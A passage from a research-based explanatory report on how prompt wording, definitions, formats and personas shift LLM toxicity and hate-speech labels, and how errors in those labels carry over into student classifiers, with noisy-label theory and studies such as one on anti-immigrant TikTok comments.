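| Toxicity in games (GameTox) | Hate, threats, extremism, insults and anything else that spoils the game | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | Insults, threats and any profanity | +5.1 | 89.1% |
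| General toxicity (Perspective) | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in games (CONDA) | Insults and profanity, but also sarcasm and veiled insults | +13.1 | 88.5% |

No definition was tested on the dataset it came from, so the rows cover slightly different mixes of texts, and small differences between them mean little. Overall, though, definitions limited to attacks on identity groups led the models to flag too few texts, and those that included rudeness or sarcasm led them to flag too many.

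Stated confidence was not consistently lower when the prompt contained a wrong definition. It averaged 87.0% with no definition, 88.1% with the right one and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. A platform that kept only the labels its LLM gave with high confidence would therefore not notice that it had used the wrong definition.

This kind of over-labelling is mostly the prompt writer's fault, since the models roughly followed the prompt. Perspective's definition of toxicity is the most familiar one in the field, and a forum that bans only hate speech could easily copy it. The LLM would then label ordinary rudeness toxic, although the forum allows it.

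The choice of borrowed definition affects accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On comments from the Fox News website, which people had labelled for hate speech, accuracy was 78.4% with the Twitter definition of hate speech and 61.6% with the CONDA definition of toxicity in games. Casanova and colleagues compare this gap of 17 points with an average difference of 5 points between models, and conclude that the definition matters more than the choice of model. But on the other four datasets, the best and worst borrowed definitions were only six to eight points apart.

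A model that follows definitions closely is also more likely to make errors because of them. With the Twitter definition of hate speech, the open model Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its original errors but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to incorrect ones.

### Adding exceptions to a definition

A platform can also keep its definition and add to it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 published definitions of hate speech into 14 building blocks, such as the target, the harm done and what doesn't count as hate speech. They combined these blocks into new definitions and tested them on three fairly small open models.

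Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt could make one model flag more harmless texts and another flag fewer. Llama 3 already flagged too many harmless texts, and with a definition it flagged even more, though it missed less hate speech. Mistral had the opposite problem of missing a lot of hate speech, and a definition reduced its false positives. So we can't assume that even a good definition will make a labeller more lenient.

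Stating an exception had a more predictable effect. Melis and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions may be offensive but are not hate speech. Mistral's error rate on harmless texts that look hateful fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. But the exception also made Mistral miss more disguised hate speech, raising its error rate on those texts from about 20% to 29%.

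Some false positives were very hard to eliminate. Llama 3, the best of the three models, labelled as toxic about 94% of harmless test sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" People who argue against abuse often repeat it, so a filter trained on these labels could remove their replies along with the abuse.

### The same definition in a different format

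Changing the prompt can change the labels even when the definition stays the same. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech, and varied only how they presented the task. The models labelled both categories in one prompt, in either order, or each category in a separate prompt. They received either one tweet or six at a time, and in some formats they also had to state their confidence. Together these options made twelve formats, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

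The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and format. The tweets were the same every time, so at least some of these figures must be badly wrong under any single definition of hate speech. Much of the spread came from differences between models. GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the tweets as hate speech on average, and the newer GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%.

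The average effects of format were smaller. Giving the models six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points, so trying to measure how reliable the labels are can change them. Asking about both categories together, with offensive language first, raised the share labelled offensive by 2.7 points and the share labelled hateful by 2.3.

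These averages combine very different results from different models. Labelling comments in batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Batching saves money when there are hundreds of thousands of comments to label, but its effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

Running the same prompt again would not reveal the problem, because an LLM can look very reliable by repeating the same mistakes. When Reiter and colleagues repeated a format with the same model, the median kappa between the labels was 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). It was 0.76 between formats and 0.54 between the models and the human majority.

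Reiter and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty in the share of hate speech estimated from these labels. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives a margin of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The margin grows to 17.7 points when it also accounts for the choice of model and format. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt would reduce only the sampling error.

People are also sensitive to format, but less so than LLMs. An earlier project collected ratings of the same tweets through five versions of a survey. The share that people labelled as hate speech varied between versions with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 5.1 points for the LLMs across the six formats that didn't ask for confidence. This comparison is rough because people and models did not receive identical formats. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets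 that people labelled offensive by about six points, but raised the share for LLMs. Testing a prompt on human raters first may therefore give the wrong idea of how it will affect an LLM's labels.

### Rating scales

A prompt can ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, and the platform then chooses a cut-off to turn ratings into labels. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) provides the best evidence that current models handle rating prompts well. In the study, ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the toxicity of 521 machine-written sentences. The prompts used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of detail. Fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted all the models' ratings to that scale.

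The models' average ratings differed from people's by 0.16 points in a typical set-up. The difference was largest on the scale from −3 to 3, where the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average and by as much as 0.76. On the other three scales, the average deviation was between 0.10 and 0.13.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero causes the problem. On this scale, −3 means completely harmless, so 0 is halfway to very toxic. A model that treats 0 as "neutral" could give it to a bland sentence, which would then convert to 4 out of 7. Consistent with this, the problem shrank when the prompt explained what each number meant. More detailed prompts in general also reduced the average deviation for toxicity, from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

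The older classifiers did much worse. On average, Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03 points too low. On this evidence, a recent LLM with almost any reasonable prompt matches human toxicity ratings more closely than the tools it would replace.

However, a small average deviation can still mean a large change in the share labelled toxic. If many comments score just below the cut-off, a shift of 0.3 points could push a lot of them over it. The cut-off can matter more than the scale. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged far fewer harmless news comments when only a 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as toxic than when it had to answer yes or no. The machine-written sentences may also be easier to judge than real replies, which often depend on earlier comments.

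The prompt can also change which model looks best. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models for agreement with people in four of the twelve combinations of scale and detail, but ninth in two others. A platform that compares models using a single prompt could easily pick the wrong model.

High accuracy also doesn't show whether a labeller tends to be too strict or too lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found this in a separate task, where models marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. More detailed prompts hardly changed the accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but they made the models stricter. Wrong answers that the models accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompts and only 52% with the longest. If the same is true of toxicity labels, two equally accurate prompts could lead to quite different numbers of wrongly removed comments.

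### Personas

Some prompts assign the model a persona. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had two small open models label 571 posts as 1,000 different personas, including a retiree in Auckland who enjoys Sunday barbecues. Each model also labelled the posts 1,000 times without a persona. Agreement with the human labels varied far more between personas than between runs without one.

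These differences were consistent across repeated runs. Fröhling and colleagues took 30 personas with high, middling or low agreement and ran each another 30 times, and the personas came out in almost the same order. This is worse for a training set than random noise, because a persona would skew all the labels in the same way. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) likewise reports that hate-speech labels change when the model plays different personality types.

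*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) looks at over-labelling more directly, using a dataset in which people had sorted posts into normal, offensive and hateful. With almost every persona, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, labelled more than half of the offensive posts as hate speech. Qwen3 did this much less, though it often labelled normal posts as offensive. On a platform that bans hate speech but allows offensive language, GPT-OSS's mistakes would cause more wrongful removals than Qwen3's.

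The model over-flagged less with the personas that brought its labels closest to the human ones, including "male", "right-wing", "white" and "atheist". That is a poor reason to give a moderation model one of these personas, because the human labels reflect the views of whoever did the rating, and the persona may only bring the model closer to those people.

### Why the prompt has these effects

Atreja and colleagues write that the reasons for the shifts they found are unclear, and suggest that differences in the models' design or training may play a part. The later experiments provide fairly good evidence that a broader definition makes a model flag more. The definitions that Casanova and colleagues swapped also differed in length and in whether they described harmless comments, so breadth may not explain the whole effect. But Melis and colleagues changed one building block at a time, and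 narrowing the definition with an exception also reduced false positives on misleading texts in their experiment.

Another possibility is that LLMs tend to say yes when asked whether a comment is toxic, just as people tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. Falcon's accuracy was 17.7% when it had to answer yes or no and 37.7% when it gave a number, which is consistent with this. Asking whether the comment is harmless would test the explanation, because a model that called nearly everything toxic out of a tendency to agree should then call nearly everything harmless. Neither Atreja and colleagues nor Reiter and colleagues tried this.

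It also seems plausible that writing out reasons makes a model more likely to label a comment toxic, since almost any comment can sound hostile if one looks for hostility. Falcon's 13-point jump may not be evidence for this, because the full-length prompts asked for the answer on the first line and the explanation on the second. An LLM writes its output in order, so if Falcon followed the prompt, it produced the label before any explanation. Either the request for an explanation was enough to change the label, or Falcon did not follow the requested order, as it failed to follow many other instructions.

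Explanations don't always make a model harsher, either. When Atreja and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether film reviews were positive or negative, it called 20% of them neutral when it gave no explanation and 54% when it gave one. To test how reasoning affects toxicity labels, researchers would need to run the same prompt with the explanation before the label and then after it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that how much their models reasoned before answering affected neither accuracy nor strictness, but they tested this only on the exam answers, not on toxicity.

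## How wrong labels change what a classifier learns

Training fits a student classifier to whatever the comments labelled toxic have in common, rather than to each label separately, so some of the labeller's errors disappear and others grow. The theory of learning from noisy labels, much of which is older than LLMs, explains fairly precisely which errors do which.

### Errors that ignore the text

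In the simplest case, a labeller's chance of error depends only on whether a comment is toxic. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what a classifier learns from such labels. Let h(x) be the chance that people call comment x toxic, a the labeller's false-positive rate, and b its false-negative rate, the share of toxic comments that it labels harmless.

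A comment can get the label "toxic" in two ways. Either people call it toxic and the labeller agrees, which has probability (1 − b)h(x), or people call it harmless and the labeller flags it anyway, which has probability a(1 − h(x)). Adding these gives

P(labelled toxic) = (1 − b)h(x) + a(1 − h(x)) = a + (1 − a − b)h(x)

With enough examples and a flexible enough model, the student's score for x approaches this probability. If the student flags every comment that scores above one half, it flags x when

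h(x) > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

The division requires a + b to be less than 1, which means the labeller flags a larger share of toxic comments than of harmless ones. With perfect labels, the bar would be 0.5. Errors lower the bar when (0.5 − a)/(1 − a − b) < 0.5. Multiplying both sides by 2(1 − a − b) gives 1 − 2a < 1 − a − b, which simplifies to a > b.

Random errors therefore make the student too strict only if the labeller wrongly flags a larger share of the harmless comments than it misses of the toxic ones. Haiku did not meet this condition. It wrongly flagged 18.8% of the harmless comments (a) and missed 35% of the toxic ones (b), although it raised more than six false alarms for every toxic comment it missed, because harmless comments are so common. If those errors were random, the bar would rise to 0.312/0.462, or 0.68, and the student would flag too few comments even though its training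 labels call almost three times as many comments toxic as really are.

In the check by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini flagged about 18% of harmless comments (a) and missed about 7% of toxic ones (b). A student trained on labels with those error rates would flag a comment when its probability of being toxic exceeded 0.43, instead of 0.5. Qwen flagged more than half of the harmless news comments, which would push the threshold below zero, so the student would flag everything.

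Random errors do not change how the student ranks comments, because its score still rises with h(x). *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper about telescope data, similarly concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. For Haiku, that threshold would be 0.42 on the student's score, because a comment with h(x) = 0.5 scores 0.188 + 0.462 × 0.5.

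### Errors that follow the text

Much of the theory assumes random errors, but *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, warns that real labels may not fit this assumption. Random errors multiply any difference in toxicity between two groups of comments by 1 − a − b, which is 0.46 for Haiku, so they can shrink a trend but never reverse it, as Yue proves. But Haiku's labels reversed the slight fall in toxicity with reply depth, so some of its errors must depend on the comment.

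Newer models can also make errors that are unevenly spread among items of the same class. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), a study of labelling items in networks, found this with GPT-5.4-mini on two datasets, although the model's labels were almost all correct on two others.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula still holds if the rates a and b vary from text to text, becoming a(x) and b(x). For a comment that everyone finds harmless, h(x) is 0 and the student's score is a(x). At a threshold of one half, the student flags the comment if the labeller flags more than half of the comments that the student cannot distinguish from it.

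A hypothetical student classifier, cruder than any real filter, sees only whether a comment contains no second-person words, one to three, or four or more. Yue's counts give the share of harmless comments in each group, and Haiku's flag rate for the middle group can be calculated from its overall flag rate.

| Second-person words | Share of harmless comments | Haiku flags | Toy student flags |
|---|---|---|---|
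| None | 61% | 12% | 0% |
| One to three | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Four or more | 6% | 51% | 100% |
| All harmless comments | 100% | 19% | 6% |

The student has to treat all comments in a group alike, so it gives each group the more common label. The table leaves out toxic comments, but there are too few to change the more common label in any group. The student doesn't repeat Haiku's scattered errors on comments without "you", but it flags every harmless comment that contains the word four or more times, twice as many as Haiku flagged. The overall false-positive rate still falls by two thirds, so anyone who checked only that rate would think the student had improved on its teacher.

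The jump from 51% to 100% depends on the threshold. The student would have flagged none of the group if Haiku had flagged 49% of it, or if the platform had set its threshold at 0.7.

A real student model also uses the rest of the comment, which can make its errors more like Haiku's. When Yue had Haiku label a sample again, only 2.4% of the labels changed, so the text almost entirely determines Haiku's errors. A student with enough capacity and data could in principle learn all of them and have the same 18.8% false-positive rate. An error is "random" for the student only if it can't predict the error. A small model will probably fail to learn many of Haiku's odder mistakes, but it can easily learn those that depend on the number of "you"s.

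### Why easy cues take over

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can predict the majority label much more often than it occurs in the training data. In the paper's example, 75% of the training examples have one label, and the features barely separate the two classes. The classifier then predicts the more common label almost every time, because that minimises its errors. In a moderation dataset, the more common label is usually "harmless", so this effect makes a student flag fewer comments overall. It makes the student flag more only among kinds of comments that the labeller mostly marks as toxic.

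Leino and colleagues also describe a distortion that more training data can correct. When data are scarce, the usual training method gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of those features point to "toxic" than to "harmless", the classifier over-predicts toxicity even when the labels are evenly split.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that classifiers exaggerated patterns in their training data mainly when an example's group was easier to recognise than its class. The study did not cover moderation, but the finding seems to apply to comments containing the word "you", since spotting a pronoun is much easier than judging whether a remark is rude.

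A classifier can learn misleading cues even when its labels are correct. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that had learned to associate the phrase "I must remind you that" with harmless chatbot answers, and therefore passed an answer that explained how to reach the dark web. A phrase misleadingly associated with toxic answers would cause false alarms instead.

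More labels from the same LLM won't fix systematic errors. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that, with two classes, no training method that uses only the labels can guarantee an excess error rate below half the share of comments on which the labels favour the wrong answer. This limit holds however many examples the method has, because the labels alone can't show whether those comments are toxic or the labeller is wrong about them.

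They also proved that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best possible guarantee. The proof assumes the student is flexible enough to represent the best classifier for the noisy labels, and that the training comments come from the same mix as the ones it will classify. A small filter trained on last year's comments may meet neither condition.

### What happens in real training

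Experiments with real classifiers mostly agree with the theory. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on news articles in four categories. Its accuracy dropped by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong at random. Even then, the correct label was still the most common one, at 30%, against about 23% for each of the others. With only two labels, toxic and harmless, the wrong label becomes the more common one once random errors pass 50%.

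BERT did much worse when label errors depended on the text than when they were random. For news in Hausa, the labels came from keyword rules, such as labelling a text "Africa" if it named an African country. About half of the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels. The comparison with the English results isn't entirely fair, because the Hausa dataset had about 2,000 training examples and the English one had 108,000. But the type of error probably mattered too. The researchers found that, partway through training, BERT fitted correct labels much better than random wrong ones, but it learned the keyword errors at about the same rate as the correct labels.

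LLM labelling errors also harm a student model more than random errors do, at least when the task is to find names in text. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained one model on GPT-3.5's labels and another on labels with simulated errors. The simulated errors mixed up the same categories about as often, but were placed on random words. The model trained on GPT-3.5's labels had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100, compared with 68.6 for simulated errors and 94.0 for correct labels. GPT-3.5 labelled this data poorly, with an error level of about 46%, so a more accurate LLM would do less damage.

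A student also makes errors of its own. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), another study of finding names in text, 37% of the student's false positives were in places that the LLM had labelled correctly. The other 63% were in places where the LLM had also made an error.

A model trained for too long can start to reproduce the scattered errors. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes how a model first learns general patterns, then stays at about the same accuracy for a while, and finally starts memorising individual wrong labels. Stopping in the middle phase can give results close to those from clean labels. Stopping then works much less well for patterned errors, because the model memorises them without this delay. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that their model memorised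 real errors immediately and simulated ones only later.

According to the theory in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), a model that memorises its labels repeats errors at the rate they occur in the data. In the toy example, a student that memorised Haiku's labels would flag about 12% of the harmless comments without "you" and 51% of those that use it four or more times, the same rates as Haiku. Overfitting would therefore bring back the scattered errors, but it would also keep the patterned ones from becoming more common than they are in Haiku's labels.

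### Thresholds, weights and the choice of comments

The results above mostly assume a threshold of one half, but a platform may choose another. Menon and colleagues show that if a labeller makes both kinds of error equally often on any given text, and less than half the time, the one-half threshold still gives the right answers, but other thresholds don't. Suppose both error rates are 20% for some kind of comment. A clearly harmless comment of that kind then scores 0.2 and a clearly toxic one scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the student flags only comments with h(x) above 0.83. If the platform sends everything above 0.15 to human reviewers, the reviewers get every harmless comment of this kind, but none of the clearly harmless comments of a kind the labeller gets wrong only 5% of the time.

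Class weighting also shifts the threshold. Toxic comments are rare, so developers often give each one more weight in training. If a toxic example counts w times as much as a harmless one, the student flags a comment when the chance of a toxic label is above 1/(1 + w). Haiku labels 22% of comments toxic, so giving both labels equal total weight requires a w of about 3.5, which lowers the threshold to 22%.

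In the toy example, the student would then also flag every comment with one to three second-person words, and its false-positive rate would rise from 6% to 39%. Some of that strictness comes from the weighting itself, because even with perfect labels, a student trained with equal weighting would flag any comment whose chance of being toxic exceeds the base rate of 7.6%. Natarajan and colleagues instead use weights to cancel the effect of random errors.

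Choosing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments for the training set has the same effect as equal weighting. Another common way to get enough toxic examples is to search for likely abuse. Yue used one collection of Gab conversations that other researchers had retrieved with hate keywords, and 43% of it was hate speech. A student trained on a collection like this learns a high base rate of toxicity. If it gives a comment a score of 0.5, the same evidence on a site where only 7.6% of comments are toxic would imply about a 10% chance that the comment is toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places.

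An LLM can also select which comments get labelled. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Llama 3.3 screened 277,902 German TikTok comments for discussion of immigration or related topics before any were labelled for hostility to immigrants. If a student classifier learns only from comments that pass such a filter, it is never trained on ordinary conversation labelled harmless, so its scores for ordinary conversation are unreliable.

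### Yes-or-no labels and probabilities

Platforms can train a classifier on the LLM's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Suppose the LLM assigns a 55% chance of toxicity to every comment of a certain harmless kind. With yes-or-no labels, all of these comments are labeled "toxic", and the classifier learns to score them close to 1. If it trains on the probabilities, it scores them near 0.55, and a platform that acts only on scores above 0.7 doesn't flag them.

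Training a classifier on an LLM's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels preserves the LLM's uncertainty but doesn't correct its bias. If the LLM gives harmless comments containing the word "you" a 90% chance of being toxic, the classifier will learn to do the same.

For tasks with more than two categories, the LLM can name its two best answers instead of one. According to the theory in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), a student trained on two answers needs the right label only to be more common than each wrong one, while a student trained on single answers needs it to be more common by some margin. This is less useful when the only labels are toxic and non-toxic, because two answers cover every possibility.

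### Why a test can miss the problem

Developers normally hold back some of their labelled comments to test the student. If the LLM that labelled the training data also labelled those comments, the test measures how closely the student imitates the LLM. For example, a student that copied Haiku exactly would score 100% on a test set labelled by Haiku, but only 80% against the raters' labels. A student that matched the raters perfectly would score 80% on the Haiku test, so a developer who relied on that test would choose the copy of Haiku. Roblox avoided this problem by testing its voice classifier on human labels.

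Using a different LLM as the judge, as Google's advertising team did, helps only if the two models make different mistakes. All seven LLMs in Yue's comparison over-flagged "you", so a test set labelled by any of them would probably hide much of that error.

In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested student classifiers on human labels. They warn that students trained on GPT-4's labels may make "correlated but unobservable errors", and argue that this training would magnify the LLM's biases. The theory supports this for patterned errors that the student can easily learn, but scattered errors should shrink.

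Even a test against human labels can miss a pattern in the errors if it gives only one overall score. Yue compared four prompts for Haiku. The one that agreed best with the raters included eight labelled examples and raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27. It also steepened the false rise in toxicity with reply depth by 0.29 percentage points per level. A developer who picked the prompt with the highest agreement would have got slightly better labels overall, but ones more biased against replies deep in a conversation.

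## Experiments with classifiers trained on language-model labels

Several groups have trained student classifiers on LLM labels and compared them with students trained on human labels. The LLM-trained students usually come close to the human-trained ones overall and sometimes beat them, but some also flag more harmless texts. The researchers scored all the students on stored texts that people had labelled. None of the studies ran a student on a live platform or measured how many posts it removed. It is also only an inference that a student trained on Haiku's labels would over-flag comments containing "you".

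### Fourteen social-science tasks

In an early comparison, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested small classifiers trained on GPT-4 labels against ones trained on human labels. They repeated 14 classification tasks from published social-science studies. The human labels for these tasks were in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training. For each task, they tried a prompt on 250 human-labelled texts, improved it, and then had GPT-4 label 1,000 more. They trained the classifiers on either those labels or 1,000 human labels, and tested them on another 1,000 human-labelled texts. The table shows the median results.

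| Student | Precision, human labels | Precision, GPT-4 labels | Recall, human labels | Recall, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

All three student models had higher recall but lower precision when trained on GPT-4's labels than when trained on human labels. Suppose 100 texts in a collection belong to the category. At the median figures, BERT trained on human labels would find 54 of them and wrongly flag 22 others, while BERT trained on GPT-4's labels would find 74 and wrongly flag 74 others. This is only an illustration, because the median precision and the median recall may come from different tasks. GPT-4's own labels had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.80, so BERT had largely reproduced GPT-4's labeling.

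The students trained on human labels had an advantage because their training labels and the test labels came from the same studies. They could learn the habits of those studies' coders, while GPT-4 had only the instructions, which the researchers had worded with the help of the 250 trial texts. Some of GPT-4's "false positives" may therefore be reasonable readings of the instructions. But a platform would face the same problem if its LLM applied the rules more broadly than its moderators do.

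When only a few human labels were available, GPT-4's labels were clearly the better choice for training. BERT trained on 250 human labels had a median F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.59 for 1,000 GPT-4 labels and 0.62 for 1,000 human labels. The 250 human labels were more useful for checking GPT-4's prompt than as training data.

Most of these tasks weren't about toxicity, but LLMs also tend to have high recall and low precision on toxicity. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) compared LLMs with small classifiers trained on human toxicity labels, using 982 test texts, 47% of which were toxic. It didn't train any classifiers on the LLMs' labels. BERT had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.79, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 21%. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.85, or a false-positive rate of about 33%. When GPT-4o had to reason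 step by step first, its false-positive rate fell to about 24% and its recall to 0.71.

### Hostile comments about immigrants on TikTok

The fullest test of abuse classifiers trained on language-model labels is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues. They wanted a classifier that could detect hostility to immigrants in comments under German political parties' TikTok videos. After Llama 3.3 screened out comments on other subjects, 25,974 remained. GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 each labelled all of them, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000.

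Both the people and the models answered two questions about each comment: whether it refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Hakimi and colleagues had originally given people a single question, but split it in two because the raters agreed so little (kappa was 0.175). The researchers also tried a one-question prompt on GPT-5.2.

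GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the 25,974 comments hostile when asked one question and 21.8% when asked two. People labelled 21.7% of the test set hostile.

That match is misleading because the two figures describe different comments. The test set came from the 5,000 comments chosen for human labelling. To get enough hostile examples, the researchers had made sure that 40% of those 5,000 were comments GPT-5.2 had flagged with the one-question prompt. With two questions, GPT-5.2 labelled 28.1% of the 5,000 hostile, while the crowd labelled 22.8% hostile. GPT-5.2 therefore still over-labelled, but much less than with one question.

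The same numbers give a rough estimate of what the crowd would have said about all 25,974 comments. The crowd confirmed 49% of the one-question prompt's positive labels. For the crowd's total to reach 22.8%, it must also have labelled about 5.3% of the other comments hostile. In the full collection, the prompt flagged 30.2% and left 69.8%, so the crowd's share would be

0.302 × 0.49 + 0.698 × 0.053 ≈ 0.185

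or about 18.5%. On this estimate, GPT-5.2 over-labelled by about three percentage points with two questions and by about twelve with one.

The improvement may not come entirely from asking two questions, because the definition changed too. The one-question prompt counted "opposition towards immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, or immigration policies" as anti-immigrant, which would include mere criticism of asylum policy. The second of the two questions asked only how the comment portrays people. The broader definition coincided with more flags, as in the experiments by Casanova and colleagues. Separating the two effects would require testing a single question that uses the narrower definition.

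Some improvements were large. For example, people labelled 33% of the comments on welfare and economic competition hostile, while GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of them hostile when asked one question and 34% when asked two.

### How many positive labels the crowd confirmed

Even with two questions, the crowd confirmed only 61% of GPT-5.2's positive labels. About four in ten of the "hostile" examples used to train a classifier on these labels were therefore not hostile according to the crowd.

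But GPT-5.2's positive labels held up about as well as a single crowd worker's would have. On the comments that several crowd workers labelled, two workers agreed 80% of the time, and each worker labelled about 24% of comments hostile on average. So on about 10% of comments, the first worker would say "hostile" and the second would not. The two would agree on "hostile" for the other 14%, which is roughly 58% of the comments the first worker labelled hostile.

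The workers also differed a lot in strictness. In the main round, one labelled 37% of the comments hostile and another 16%. This matters for the comparison of students, because each of the 3,800 comments in the human training set had a label from only one worker, while the 1,200 comments held back for testing and tuning had three to six labels each.

An expert's labels suggest that Qwen's extra flags were mostly mistakes. The expert labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them but with Qwen on only 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, Qwen had flagged the comment and the expert had not. The expert's notes describe some of these comments as calling for restrictive policies without disparaging anyone.

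### How the TikTok students performed

Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on each set of labels, ten times each with different random seeds. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile comments and for all other comments. The LLM labels in this experiment came from the two-question prompt.

| Student | Human, 3,800 labels | GPT-5.2, 3,800 labels | GPT-5.2, 24,774 labels | Qwen3.5, 24,774 labels |
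|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| GBERT | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| XLM-R | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

Three of the four student classifiers did better when trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels than when trained on human labels. Much of that advantage comes from quantity, since GPT-5.2 supplied more than six times as many labels as the crowd workers. With equal numbers of labels, only ModernGBERT did clearly better when trained on GPT-5.2's, and the other three did about as well with either set. That is still a good result for an LLM, because the human-trained classifiers had learned from the same six people who labelled the test set.

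Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were no more prone to false alarms than those trained on human labels. On average, they wrongly flagged 2.15 harmless comments for every hostile one they missed, compared with 2.13 for the classifiers trained on human labels. Of the about 800 harmless comments in the test set, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels wrongly flagged between 111 and 124, depending on the model (about 14% to 16%), and those trained on human labels wrongly flagged between 118 and 150 (about 15% to 19%).

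Classifiers trained on Qwen's labels flagged more comments. They wrongly flagged 3.23 comments for every hostile one they missed, and their false-positive rate was about 19% to 21%. They also missed fewer hostile comments, so their macro-F1 was similar to that of classifiers trained on human labels.

The one-question labels had a similar effect, with 2.8 to 3.7 false alarms per missed comment. The formula for random errors would predict that these labels make students too strict. On the 5,000 shared comments, the one-question prompt wrongly flagged about 27% of the harmless comments and missed about 15% of the hostile ones, while the two-question prompt wrongly flagged about 15% and missed about 27%. Yet at full scale, students trained on the two sets of labels had macro-F1 scores within 0.021 of each other, and German BERT scored higher with the one-question labels.

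GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, and the screening by Llama cost about $6 more. The paper puts the cost of the 3,800 human training labels at $316, so the LLM's labels cost about a tenth as much in total. This somewhat overstates the saving, because the paper divides the human budget equally among the comments, although each test comment was labelled by three to six people. Dividing the budget by the number of individual judgements gives about $194 for the training labels, or seven times GPT-5.2's $28. The LLM still labelled far more comments for less money, but a platform would also have to pay people to label a test set.

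### Comments about border control

GPT-5.2's two-question labels were much too strict on one topic, border control. Of 51 comments about it, people labelled 33% hostile, while GPT-5.2 labelled 82% hostile and Qwen 88%. With the other prompts and settings that Hakimi and colleagues tried, the share labelled hostile ranged from 78% to 96%. The one-question prompt wrongly flagged a comment that said only that "this border was protected before too".

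The written guidelines may be part of the cause. They list demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility, and an LLM could apply that line more literally than the crowd workers did, though both had the same guidelines. The workers also found these comments very hard to judge, and their agreement on the 13 border comments with several human labels was barely better than chance.

The student classifiers learned the error. Border comments' share of false positives was 5.1 times their share of the test set for students trained on GPT-5.2 labels, 4.1 times for those trained on Qwen labels, and 2.4 times for those trained on human labels. The test set contained only about 11 border comments, so these ratios depend on a few cases. Leaving those comments out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004.

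Such a small sample is weak evidence about how often a student would wrongly flag comments on borders. But if a party posted a video about border checks, most of the comments might be on the topic with the worst labels.

### More confident mistakes

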